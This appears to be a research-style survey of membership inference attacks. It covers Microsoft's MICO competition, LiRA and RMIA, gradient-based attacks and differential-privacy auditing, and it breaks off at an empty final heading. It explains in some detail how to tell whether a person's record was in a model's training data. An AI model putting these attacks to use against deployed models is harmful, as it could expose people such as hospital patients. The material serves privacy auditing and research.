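# Measuring membership inference risk in trained models: Microsoft's MICO competition and what followed

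## The question and the contest Microsoft designed, up to November 2022

Membership inference is the attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. Whoever makes the attempt already has the record.

That bit can matter a good deal. Suppose a hospital trains an image classifier on its patients' scans and lets outsiders use it. An outsider who has one person's scan and can establish that the model trained on it learns that the person was a patient there. Microsoft gave this example in November 2022, when it announced the Microsoft Membership Inference Competition (MICO), a public contest in attacks of this kind. If the training set contained only patients with one disease, the outsider also learns the person's diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had pointed out that danger in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning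 Models*, which presented the first such attack on classifiers.

### From confidence to shadow models

A classifier returns a probability for each possible class, and the highest of these is its confidence. Models often overfit, meaning they perform better on their training records than on new records from the same population. So the simplest attack is to query the target model (the model under attack) with a record and call the record a member of the training set if the confidence exceeds some threshold.

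Because records differ in difficulty, a single confidence threshold mistakes easy records for training records. Almost any competent model will classify a scan of a textbook fracture with high confidence, whether or not that scan was in its training set, while a model may classify an unusual scan with low confidence even if it trained on it.

To improve on a hand-picked threshold, Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which have been central to the field ever since. The attacker trains several of these models to imitate the target, using training data the attacker knows, and collects their outputs on records that were and were not in that data. The attacker then trains a classifier on these labelled outputs (in the original version, one for each class) to distinguish members from non-members, and applies it to the target. The method reached a median accuracy of 94% against models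 trained by Google's cloud service and 74% against those trained by Amazon's, using 10,000 retail records. Its accuracy exceeded 70% on a dataset of Texas hospital discharges.

All of this needed only black-box access, in which the attacker sends in records and sees the model's outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has its weights and can compute gradients from them. A company that ships a model inside a phone app gives white-box access to anyone who takes the app apart.

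### Counting successes

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker chooses a threshold above which a record counts as a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attacker flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members the attacker wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

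Until about 2021, most authors reported accuracy or AUC. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that both metrics are misleading, using two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same accuracy, but the first is a serious breach of privacy for a few people and the second is useless.

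Real attacks can fail in the same way. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, a simple attack that thresholds the model's loss (its error on the record) was 60% accurate. But among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where its guesses of membership should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at identifying non-members, which does little harm. Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the TPR at a very low fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

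### Differential privacy

The standard defence comes with a proof. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta .$$

Changing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. A small ε means that the trained model would have looked much the same without that person's record, and so reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. With ε = ∞ there is no guarantee.

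For neural networks the usual way to get such a guarantee is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training takes a batch of records, averages the gradients of the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. DP-SGD computes the gradient g of each record separately and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed length C. It then adds random noise before taking the step:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\,\min\!\big(1,\tfrac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

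Clipping limits how much one record can contribute to a step, and the noise obscures that contribution. The parameter σ sets the size of the noise relative to C. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The developers of Opacus, an open-source library for this kind of training, advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of training records. They use 10⁻⁵ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

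### Attacks without a common yardstick

By 2022 researchers had published many attacks but had no good way to rank them. One reason was the choice of metric, since ranking by accuracy could put a weaker attack above a stronger one. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran eight earlier attacks under the same conditions, the loss threshold attack had an accuracy of 59.4% on CIFAR-10 but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Another attack had an accuracy of only 53.5% but identified 2.2% of members at that rate.

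The target models also differed, and Carlini and colleagues complained that earlier authors often attacked models with error rates two to five times higher than theirs. Even with a fixed metric, the ranking of attacks can depend on the dataset. Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a label for surveys in computer security), compared fifteen attacks and judged some published comparisons "quite misleading". On CIFAR-10, Shokri's attack narrowly beat one that uses only the predicted label, by 34.5% to 32.8% in TPR minus FPR. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, it lost to the same attack by 58.5% to 70.6%.

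Studies also differ in what they let the attacker know. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that some studies let the attacker tune an attack with the true membership labels and others do not, so their results are not comparable. The paper's date suggests that the problem has been hard to fix.

Microsoft's organisers wrote that there was "to-date no common benchmark" for these techniques, and their first aim was to supply one. They slightly overstated the gap, since an earlier study called ML-Doctor had already assessed membership inference alongside other privacy attacks. But a contest has an advantage over a comparison by one research group, because each entrant has every reason to get the best out of a method and somebody else holds the answers. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, were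 testing their own attack against rivals that they had largely implemented themselves.

The organisers were Ahmed Salem, Giovanni Cherubin, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Andrew Paverd of Microsoft, and Ana-Maria Cretu of Imperial College London. They also hoped that contests like MICO would help to define best practice, and eventually standards, for digital privacy, and cited the public competitions through which NIST, the American standards agency, selects cryptographic algorithms.

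### The tracks and the splits

MICO was part of the first IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), held in February 2023. Submissions opened on 8 November 2022, and the organisers later moved the deadline from 12 to 26 January. Each of the four tracks offered $2,000 to the winner and $1,000 to the runner-up.

| Track | Data | Target model | ε of the three scenarios | Training data disclosed |
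|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | CIFAR-10 | 4-layer convolutional network | ∞, 10, 4 | none |
| Text | SST-2 | RoBERTa-base | ∞, 10, 4 | none |
| Tabular | Purchase-100 | 3-layer fully connected network | ∞, 10, 4 | none |
| DP Distinguisher | all three datasets | as above | 4 throughout | all but the challenge members |

SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, each labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. The organisers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base to predict these labels, as they document in Microsoft's *MICO Membership Inference Competition -- SST-2*. Purchase-100 contains shopping records sorted into a hundred classes. According to Microsoft's *MICO Purchase-100 challenge dataset*, it derives from an e-commerce dataset on the website Kaggle. The choice was debatable, because Carlini and colleagues had called the Purchase data too simple to be a meaningful benchmark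 for privacy. Within each of the first three tracks, the scenarios shared an architecture and a number of training epochs, so the main difference between them was the privacy guarantee. Entrants at first knew the two finite privacy settings only as "high" and "low", but Microsoft's *Announcing the Winners of the MICO Competition* gives the values as 10 and 4.

Each of the twelve scenarios had 200 models, for a total of 2,400, and three quarters of these were trained with differential privacy. The organisers estimated that the training took 600 GPU hours. In each scenario, 100 models were open, with all their training data disclosed. Another 50 were development models, which were used for a live scoreboard and did not affect the ranking. The remaining 50 decided the winner. Every model came with 200 records, called challenge points, and entrants had to guess which of them were in that model's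 training data. Exactly half were.

Microsoft's *MICO Differential Privacy Distinguisher challenge dataset* describes how to choose the n records a model trains on from a dataset of N. Three random seeds determine which records are included. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always reproduces the same split, so disclosing a seed discloses a list of records.

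1. The challenge seed draws 200 challenge points and leaves N − 200 other records.
2. The membership seed divides the challenge points into 100 members and 100 non-members.
3. The training seed divides the other records into n − 100 for training and N − n − 100 for measuring the model's accuracy.

The model then trains on the 100 members together with the n − 100 training records. For each open model, entrants received all three seeds. For development and final models, they received only the challenge seed, plus the training seed in the DP Distinguisher track. They did not receive the membership seed for these models, which would have revealed which records were members.

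Entrants could use the open models as shadow models. The models' training sets were public, so an entrant could look up which of the hundred had been trained on any challenge point. The organisers chose that number so that nobody would need to train more, which let people without much hardware compete. They also gave everyone white-box access, including the weights, the architecture and the training settings.

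Members and non-members also came from the same random draw, a less obvious feature of the design but at least as important. They differed only in whether the model had been trained on them, so nobody could beat chance by studying the records alone.

### The score

For each challenge point, an entrant submitted a number between 0 and 1 giving their confidence that the point was a member. The scoring program pooled these numbers across all 50 final models in a scenario, each with 200 points, for a total of 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. It then found the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the non-members (500) would count as members. The score was the share of members above that threshold.

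If an attack placed 1,000 members above the threshold in one scenario, it would score 0.20, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing. An entrant who scored 0.40 on the unprotected models, 0.14 at ε = 10 and 0.12 at ε = 4 would average 0.22, and the highest average won the track. Because one threshold applied to fifty models, an attack's scores had to be comparable across models. Because the three scenarios counted equally, a large lead on the unprotected models could outweigh a small lead on the private models, where gains were harder to achieve.

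An FPR of 10% is a hundred times the 0.1% that Carlini and colleagues recommend, and ten thousand times their stricter 0.001%. They had dismissed rates between 3% and 40% as too high to be meaningful in practice. Microsoft justified the rule by saying it represents a realistic attacker, who wants to identify as many members as possible while tolerating few errors. That justification is hard to accept for the hospital. In the example above, the attacker flags 1,500 records and about two thirds of them are members, but only because half of all challenge points are members. If one scan in a hundred were a member, the same attack on 10,000 scans would flag 20 members and 990 non-members.

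The 10% rule is more defensible than this suggests. With 5,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% allows only five false positives, so a handful of records could have decided the prizes, and a rate of 0.001% could not be measured. Some attacks also still fail at 10%. On the image classifier of Carlini and colleagues, the loss-threshold attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. The live scoreboard also showed results at other rates, along with accuracy and AUC, for information only.

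### From membership to reconstruction

Membership inference reveals a single bit of information, whether a record was in the training data. Other attackers try to infer a sensitive attribute of a training record or reconstruct the whole record. The organisers argued that since membership is the least an attacker could hope to learn, a model's resistance to membership inference is "a strong indication" that it will resist these more damaging attacks too.

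Four of the five organisers were also studying this inference more formally at the time. In another *SoK*, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) describe privacy attacks as cryptography-style games. In the basic membership game, a challenger draws a training set at random, trains a model, and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a member or a fresh record. The attacker gets the model and the record and must guess which kind of record it is. In strong membership inference, the attacker also knows every other training record and the two candidates for the last place. If the attacker can choose all of these, the game becomes differential privacy distinguishing, the worst case that the formula above guards against. MICO's first three tracks resemble the basic game, while the DP Distinguisher track borrows from the versions in which the attacker knows more.

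The organisers' argument holds up well for attribute inference, because any attack that infers attributes yields a membership attack with the same advantage over guessing. It fails in general for reconstruction. Salem and colleagues prove that a training procedure can resist the basic membership game and still be completely open to reconstruction. This is possible because the two games assume different attackers, and the one in their reconstruction game knows all the training data except one record.

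The implication holds again if the membership attacker has the same knowledge. Suppose an attack can reconstruct the missing record, with probability γ, to within less than half the distance between the two candidates. The membership attacker can run that attack and guess the candidate closer to the result. This guess is right at least as often as the reconstruction succeeds, so its advantage (twice the chance of being right, minus one) is at least 2γ − 1. A reconstruction that works 90% of the time gives an advantage of at least 0.8, so a procedure that keeps every strong membership attacker well below 0.8 rules out such a reconstruction.

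A contest can test only the attackers who enter, whereas the proof covers every attacker. The DP Distinguisher track comes closest to the conditions of the proof, but its entrants were missing 100 training records rather than one, and had to guess about challenge points drawn at random. Salem and colleagues warn that testing on random points measures the risk to an average person, and that the risk to an unusual person can be much higher.

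## The entries and the attack that won, and later work on stronger attacks

By the deadline in January 2023, 58 participants had submitted 509 entries. One of them, an anonymous entrant called tianjian10, won all four tracks.

| Track | Entries | Registered participants | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (CIFAR-10) | 300 | 45 | Anshuman Suri, University of Virginia |
| Tabular (Purchase-100) | 167 | 29 | Sarthak Gupta and Pranjal Gulati, IIT Roorkee |
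| Text (SST-2) | 25 | 29 | Major Will Fleshman, US Army |
| DP Distinguisher | 17 | 23 | none |

The image and tabular tracks, which anyone could enter without a GPU, received more than 90% of the entries. The text track required a 256 GB download, and the DP Distinguisher track required an 88 GB one. At least six of the 23 people who registered for the DP Distinguisher track submitted nothing, so tianjian10's win there means less than first place among 300 entries in the image track.

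Models without differential privacy were the easiest to attack and those at ε = 4 the hardest, as Microsoft had expected. Microsoft announced the ranking without the scores, and *MICO* (2022), the image track's page on the contest platform CodaLab, shows none to the public. Neither Suri's *My submission to the MICO Challenge* nor Gupta and Gulati's *Microsoft Membership Inference Competition* gives a final TPR. Readers can therefore learn from these sources who won, but not by how much, how much harder the ε = 4 models were to attack, or how far the best attack on them rose above the 10% that guessing achieves.

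Microsoft reported that the winner, tianjian10, used an adaptation of the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in every track, with the shadow models that the organisers had supplied.

### How LiRA works

Carlini and colleagues, who developed LiRA, treat membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses. Training involves chance, so the same procedure could have produced many different models, some with the record in their training data and some without it. The attacker has to decide which group the target came from. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the test that catches the most members at a given FPR is a threshold on the ratio

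$$\Lambda=\frac{p(\text{target}\mid\text{trained with the record})}{p(\text{target}\mid\text{trained without the record})}.$$

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so LiRA instead uses a single number, the network's confidence in the record's correct class. The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random samples from the same source as the target's data, so that the record is in some of the training sets and missing from others.
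2. The attacker queries each shadow model with the record, notes the probability p of the correct class, and converts it to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). Confidences bunch up just below 1, and the logit spreads them out into something closer to a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the logits from shadow models trained with the record, and another to the logits from those trained without it.
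4. The attacker computes the target's logit and divides its density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second.

This is the online version. The offline version uses only the shadow models trained without the record, and its score is the share of their Gaussian that lies below the target's logit:

$$\text{score}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}_{\text{target}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}\right),$$

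where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Offline LiRA is usually the weaker version, but the attacker can train all the shadow models before knowing which records to test. The online version needs shadow models that contain the very record in question.

Suppose the target's confidence in a record is 0.99, which has a logit of 4.595. If shadow models trained without the record have a mean logit of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1, the target is 2.6 deviations above the mean and the offline score is about 0.995. For an easier record, the same shadow models might average 4.0, and the same confidence would score only about 0.72, whereas a plain confidence threshold would treat both records the same.

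The online version separates the two records further. If shadow models trained with the record average a logit of 5.0 in both cases, again with a standard deviation of 1, the target's logit for the first record is about 27 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. For the easy record the ratio is 1.1, which is almost no evidence of membership.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, Carlini and colleagues report that LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks at low FPRs. The lemma guarantees that LiRA makes the best use of one number if the Gaussians are accurate, but LiRA is not necessarily the best possible attack.

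### Too few shadow models

The Gaussians were a problem in MICO because few of the open models lacked any given image. The organisers' code pools CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with its 10,000 test images, and each model trained on 50,000 of the 60,000. Each model therefore had a one in six chance of lacking a given image, so only about 17 of the 100 open models lacked it. Gupta and Gulati put the number at around 20, against 256 in the LiRA paper. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, a 2024 study discussed below, follows the LiRA set-up but gives 256 as the total number of shadow models, half of them trained with each record.

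With 17 logits, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by nearly a fifth of the true value. In the example above, an estimate of 0.8 instead of 1 would raise the offline score from 0.995 to 0.9994, and an estimate of 1.2 would lower it to 0.985. The contest applied one threshold to the pooled scores of fifty models, so even the small increase from an underestimate could lift a non-member's score above those of members.

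Gupta and Gulati rewrote LiRA from scratch and tested four refinements from the original paper. Their entry kept only one, a shared variance. They estimated a single variance from all of a model's challenge points, so they had to estimate only the mean separately for each record. The logit conversion did not help, which they put down to badly formed Gaussians.

The online attack made the entrants' results worse, although around 80 shadow models had trained on each image. They blamed the low and uneven numbers of models trained with and without each image. In their fourth experiment, they also queried the models with altered copies of each record, which did not help because the organisers had not trained on altered copies. The method that took second place in the tabular track was therefore a cut-down version of the published attack.

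### An entry built on gradients

Suri placed second in the image track with a different method. He computed 26 features for each record and used a classifier to combine them. Some features required only queries to the target model, such as the margin by which the output for the correct class exceeded the highest other output. Another was the change in loss when he added random noise to the image, and another was the number of steps in a random direction needed to change the predicted class.

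Other features required the model's weights. Suri simulated one more training step on the record and used the size of the gradient in three layers, expecting it to be smaller if the model had already trained on that record. He also computed the record's gradient in the target model and in 25 randomly chosen shadow models, then multiplied the target's gradient by each shadow model's to measure their alignment. Using 50 shadow models worked better but took too long.

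Unlike LiRA, Suri's attack did not sort those 25 shadow models by whether they had trained on the record, although the organisers had disclosed this. He used the known memberships only to train the classifiers, one for each privacy setting, on 20,000 labelled examples from the open models. An automated tool chose the type of classifier and its settings, and he says this was a real improvement over the simpler classifiers common in the field.

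To find out which features mattered, Suri shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the classifier became. The three largest effects in each scenario were:

| No guarantee (ε = ∞) | ε = 10 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size, layer 3: 0.064 | Margin: 0.053 | Sensitivity to noise: 0.028 |
| Gradient size, layer 2: 0.054 | Alignment, layer 3: 0.027 | Gradient size, layer 1: 0.027 |
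| Alignment, layer 3: 0.047 | Alignment, layer 2: 0.024 | Alignment, layer 3: 0.017 |

No single signal dominated across the three settings, which is a good reason to train separate classifiers. The finer differences are less reliable. Suri writes that alignment is the most useful signal without differential privacy, but gradient size ranks first in his measurements. Both may be defensible, because sixteen of the 26 features measure alignment in overlapping ways, and when one of them is shuffled, the classifier can still use the others. He also measured the effects of shuffling on data that included the classifiers' own training examples, so part of each effect may be due to overfitting.

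Suri's entry, which finished second on CIFAR-10 and fourth on Purchase-100, used gradient features. Microsoft's announcement credits these features to the Purchase-100 runner-up, Gupta and Gulati's entry, and calls it the only one to try them. But Gupta and Gulati's published code uses only model outputs, even in the abandoned experiments with entropy and a small neural network. Microsoft seems to have confused the runners-up from the two tracks.

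### Whether the weights help

MICO gave every entrant white-box access, yet the winner in every track used only the models' output probabilities. There was a theoretical reason to expect this, because Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) had proved in *White-box vs Black-box* that, under certain conditions, the loss on a record contains all the information an attacker can use.

Their proof assumes that training produces weights w with a probability proportional to

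$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_i m_i\,\ell(w,z_i)\Big),$$

where ℓ(w, zᵢ) is the loss on record zᵢ, mᵢ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and T measures the randomness of training. Fix the other training records and compare the probability of the target's weights with and without record z₁. The terms for the other records cancel, which leaves

$$\Lambda=\frac{\exp(-\ell(w,z_1)/T)}{\mathbb E_{w'}\big[\exp(-\ell(w',z_1)/T)\big]},$$

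with the average in the denominator running over models w′ trained without z₁. The target's weights enter only through its loss on the record. Shadow models can estimate the denominator, which is in effect a correction for the record's difficulty. If the assumption holds, calibrating the loss is the right strategy and opening up the model is a waste of effort.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the assumption does not hold for ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It fits training in which the steps shrink towards zero and the noise has a carefully chosen form, whereas SGD's step size does not vanish and its noise depends on the data. They derived a different distribution for the weights, assuming that training has settled near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, and that removing one record hardly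 changes the minimum loss or the curvature around it.

The resulting score includes the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. Leaving out the small terms for regularisation, it is

$$s=\frac{\ell(w,z_1)}{1+\mu}-\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac1n\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,u^{\top}v\Big),\qquad v=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(w,z_1),\quad u=H^{-1}\nabla L_0(w).$$

Here λ is the learning rate, μ the momentum, n the number of training records and L₀ the loss from all training records except z₁. The vector v estimates how strongly and in which direction z₁ influences the weights, and u does the same for the other records.

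An idealised case shows why this carries information about membership. If training stopped exactly at a minimum and z₁ was a member, its pull balances that of the other examples, so u = −v/n and the bracket equals −‖v‖²/n. If z₁ was not a member, the pulls of the others cancel out, so u = 0 and the bracket equals +‖v‖²/n. The sign of the bracket therefore separates the two cases even if the loss on z₁ is identical in both.

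Suri and colleagues used the score in an attack they called the Inverse Hessian Attack, and compared it with a version of LiRA that used 127 shadow models. On Purchase-100, the new attack had a TPR of 13.7% at an FPR of 1%, compared with 4.7% for LiRA, and 7.5% at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 1.0%. The gain on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, was modest, from 3.0% to 4.1% at an FPR of 1%. For telling odd from even handwritten digits, LiRA had a slightly higher TPR, 2.8% compared with 2.6%.

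These are real gains for an audit, but they do not show that a MICO entrant could have won by using the weights. To compute u, the attacker needs every other training record, and performance drops severely without them. Suri and colleagues gave black-box attacks the same records to try to separate the value of this knowledge from the value of the weights. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, one of these black-box attacks reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.791 for their own attack. Ordinary LiRA, which had less information, reached 0.767. Since the black-box attack did worse than LiRA with more information, it was not using that information well, and the comparison probably exaggerates what the weights contributed.

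The other obstacle is the computation and memory the attack needs. The networks in these experiments were tiny, and those used for the main results had at most a few dozen neurons in a hidden layer. A Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so for MICO's text model, with about 125 million weights, it would have more than 10¹⁶ entries. An approximation that avoids storing the matrix performed nearly as well, but took 85 seconds per record even on a small network.

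Entrants in the DP Distinguisher track had nearly all the other training records, but their target models were trained with DP-SGD, which the theory does not cover. tianjian10 used the same LiRA variant in this track and ignored the extra records.

The best argument for further white-box work may be that white-box attacks identify members that black-box attacks miss. At an FPR of about 30% on the smaller Purchase-100 data, the black-box LiRA identified 65% of members and the white-box Inverse Hessian Attack 64%, but their results matched for only 44% of members. Two independent attacks with those success rates would have matched for 54%. An auditor who runs only LiRA could therefore miss many records that the Inverse Hessian Attack would identify.

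### Attacks for a small budget

Most later work has kept to black-box access and tried to reduce the number of shadow models. One approach is to learn how to correct for a record's difficulty instead of fitting Gaussians for each record. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) describes a classifier that combines the target's raw score for a record with a score adjusted for difficulty. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher TPR than online LiRA at an FPR of 1% when both used 16 or fewer shadow models. Adding shadow models kept improving LiRA but made little difference to the classifier.

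RMIA, the robust membership inference attack of Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), compares the tested record with many records drawn from the general population. For each record, it divides the target model's confidence in that record by the average confidence of the shadow models. The score is the share of population records whose ratios are lower than the tested record's by at least a chosen factor.

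Suppose the target's confidence is 0.99 and the shadow models average 0.88. The ratio is 1.125, which would be unusually high if most outside records had ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. With a shadow average of 0.98, the ratio is 1.01, which is within that range. Estimating the spread for each record caused a lot of trouble in MICO. RMIA doesn't need that estimate and can run with a single shadow model. InfoRMIA, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, reformulates RMIA using information theory.

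RMIA has its advantage when few shadow models are available. Suri and colleagues describe it as performing comparably to LiRA with fewer shadow models. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) compared online versions of both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models each, and LiRA performed better.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (March 2026) brings LiRA and RMIA into a single framework and uses it to develop another attack, BaVarIA. Exponential families are a broad class of probability distributions that includes the Gaussians used in LiRA. The shared framework makes it easier to see what each attack assumes about a model's outputs and how much it has to estimate from the shadow models the attacker can train.

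## What attack scores say about privacy guarantees, 2023 to 2026

Three quarters of MICO's models came with a proven privacy guarantee. The guarantee limits what any attacker can learn, while a contest score measures what one attacker did learn. The definition of differential privacy determines how far we can judge the guarantee by the score.

### Two limits on every attack

Take the event that an attack flags a particular record. Its probability is the TPR if the model trained on the record and the FPR if it did not. Putting these into the definition gives

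$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

The definition also holds with the two datasets exchanged, and for the event that the attack does not flag the record, so

$$1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR})+\delta .$$

No attack can exceed these limits, however much computing power or side knowledge the attacker has. The numbers below leave out δ, which at a typical value of 10⁻⁵ would hardly change them.

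At ε = 4, e^ε is about 54.6. At the contest's FPR of 10%, the upper inequality limits TPR to 546%, which has no effect because TPR can't exceed 100%, and the lower one limits it to 1 − 0.9/54.6, or about 98%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the upper inequality limits TPR to about 5.5%.

| FPR | Highest TPR at ε = 4 | At ε = 8 | At ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
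| 0.001% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 22% |

Suppose an entrant caught 20% of members at an FPR of 10% on the ε = 4 models. Rearranging the upper inequality gives a lower bound of ε ≥ ln(0.20/0.10) = ln 2, or about 0.69. Catching 90% of members at the same FPR would raise that bound to only about 2.2. A weak attack at this threshold therefore cannot show that a guarantee of 4 is loose, because the true value could be anywhere between 0.69 and 4. It also cannot show that the model is safe, because someone may find a better attack.

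The ε = 8 column accounts for how the contest split its records. Some proofs compare datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record, and others compare datasets in which one record replaces another. MICO trained each model on exactly 100 of its 200 challenge points, so leaving one out meant putting another in. A swap is a removal followed by an addition, and each step can multiply a probability by e^ε. An add-or-remove guarantee of ε = 4 therefore applies to the contest only at about ε = 8, which no longer gives a useful limit at an FPR of 0.1%.

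### From a score to an audit

A privacy audit applies the same inequalities more carefully. The auditor attacks the model, derives a lower bound on ε, and compares it with the upper bound from the proof. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake. If the two bounds are close, the proof is tight.

MICO's challenge points were drawn at random, whereas auditors usually plant canaries, which are records chosen or constructed so that their presence in the training data is easy to detect. Using canaries is fair because the guarantee of differential privacy applies to every possible record, including the easiest to detect.

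An auditor also has to allow for luck. With 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, a 95% confidence calculation would reduce the 0.69 above to about 0.56, and this calculation treats the guesses as independent even though each model accounts for 200 of them. The traditional way to get independent guesses is to train the model hundreds of times, with and without one canary. This is expensive and can prove only a limited ε. If an auditor trains 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and the attack is right about all 200, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 3.3.

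In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) reduced the number of training runs needed for an audit to one.

1. The auditor picks m canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. The other training records always go in.
2. The auditor trains the model once.
3. The auditor gives each canary a score, for example one based on the model's loss.
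4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about those in between.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and finds the largest ε that would make so good a result improbable, with a probability of 5% or less.

The last step needs a limit on how often guesses can be right. Each canary has even odds of being in the training data. Under a guarantee with δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so a guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). That is 75% for ε = ln 3 and 98.2% for ε = 4.

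All the canaries influence the same weights, so one run with m canaries does not obviously give as much evidence as m separate runs. Researchers had used this shortcut before without proving it valid. Steinke and colleagues proved it by considering the coins in order. Before seeing the model, someone who knows the results of all the earlier coins still has even odds of guessing the next one. Seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so the same limit applies to each guess. The probability of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no higher than under a binomial distribution with that maximum success rate, apart from a correction for δ. The proof requires independent coins, which MICO's fixed split did not have.

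If 90 of 100 guesses are right, the audit shows that ε is at least about 1.6 (again with δ = 0). If all 100 are right, the bound rises to about 3.5, so an auditor needs more than 100 guesses, nearly all of them correct, to confirm a guarantee of ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

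Some of the gap between 1.8 and 4 may come from using only one run. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel, where training adds the noise, and uses this to work out when a single run can give a tight bound.

### When the auditor sees only the final model

The figure of 1.8 comes from an auditor who could see the weights at every step of training. The auditing literature calls this white-box access, but in MICO that term covered only the finished model's weights. Most outsiders have the same access as MICO's entrants or less, and the lower bounds they can obtain are much smaller.

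Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, tried to raise these bounds with a better attack. They trained one additional network on held-out images to predict the mean and spread of the scores any image would get as a non-member. The attack then measures how far a canary's actual score lies above that prediction. This is close to offline LiRA, with one network's predictions in place of the shadow models. They could not use LiRA itself because it needs shadow models, which a one-run audit is meant to avoid training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a later paper on designing canaries, rules out LiRA and RMIA for the same reason.

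In the main experiment, a classifier was trained on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, including half of the 5,000 canaries. Ranking canaries by a plain score gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.208, and the new attack raised it to 0.253. An ε of 0.253 corresponds to guesses that are right 56% of the time. With smaller training sets, the best average bound was 0.503, compared with 0.393 for the plain ranking.

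The improvement is fairly consistent, but the bounds remain tiny. They may be a little too high, because Liu and colleagues followed earlier work in trying many numbers of guesses and reporting the best result, while the 95% confidence applies to a number fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues also do not state the proven ε of their models, so readers cannot calculate the exact gap from their figures.

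Such a gap has two possible explanations. The proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate set of weights, so a final model on its own may leak less than the proof allows. Alternatively, the attacks may be weak. *UniAud* (2025) warns that in the second case, a one-run audit of the final model could understate the actual risk where outsiders have the least information. Researchers have not yet settled on either explanation.

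If a model already exists and cannot be retrained, an auditor cannot randomly choose which records to train it on. The auditor has to compare known members with whatever non-members are available, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to training. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing without Retraining*, found that this distribution shift can make the measured leakage much too large. Their method learns how the attack's scores depend on a record's content, uses this to estimate what non-members resembling the members would have scored, and subtracts an allowance for the error in that estimate. The result is more stable, but it depends on the assumption that similar records from the two groups would have received similar scores, which an auditor cannot fully check.

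### Bounding one attack directly

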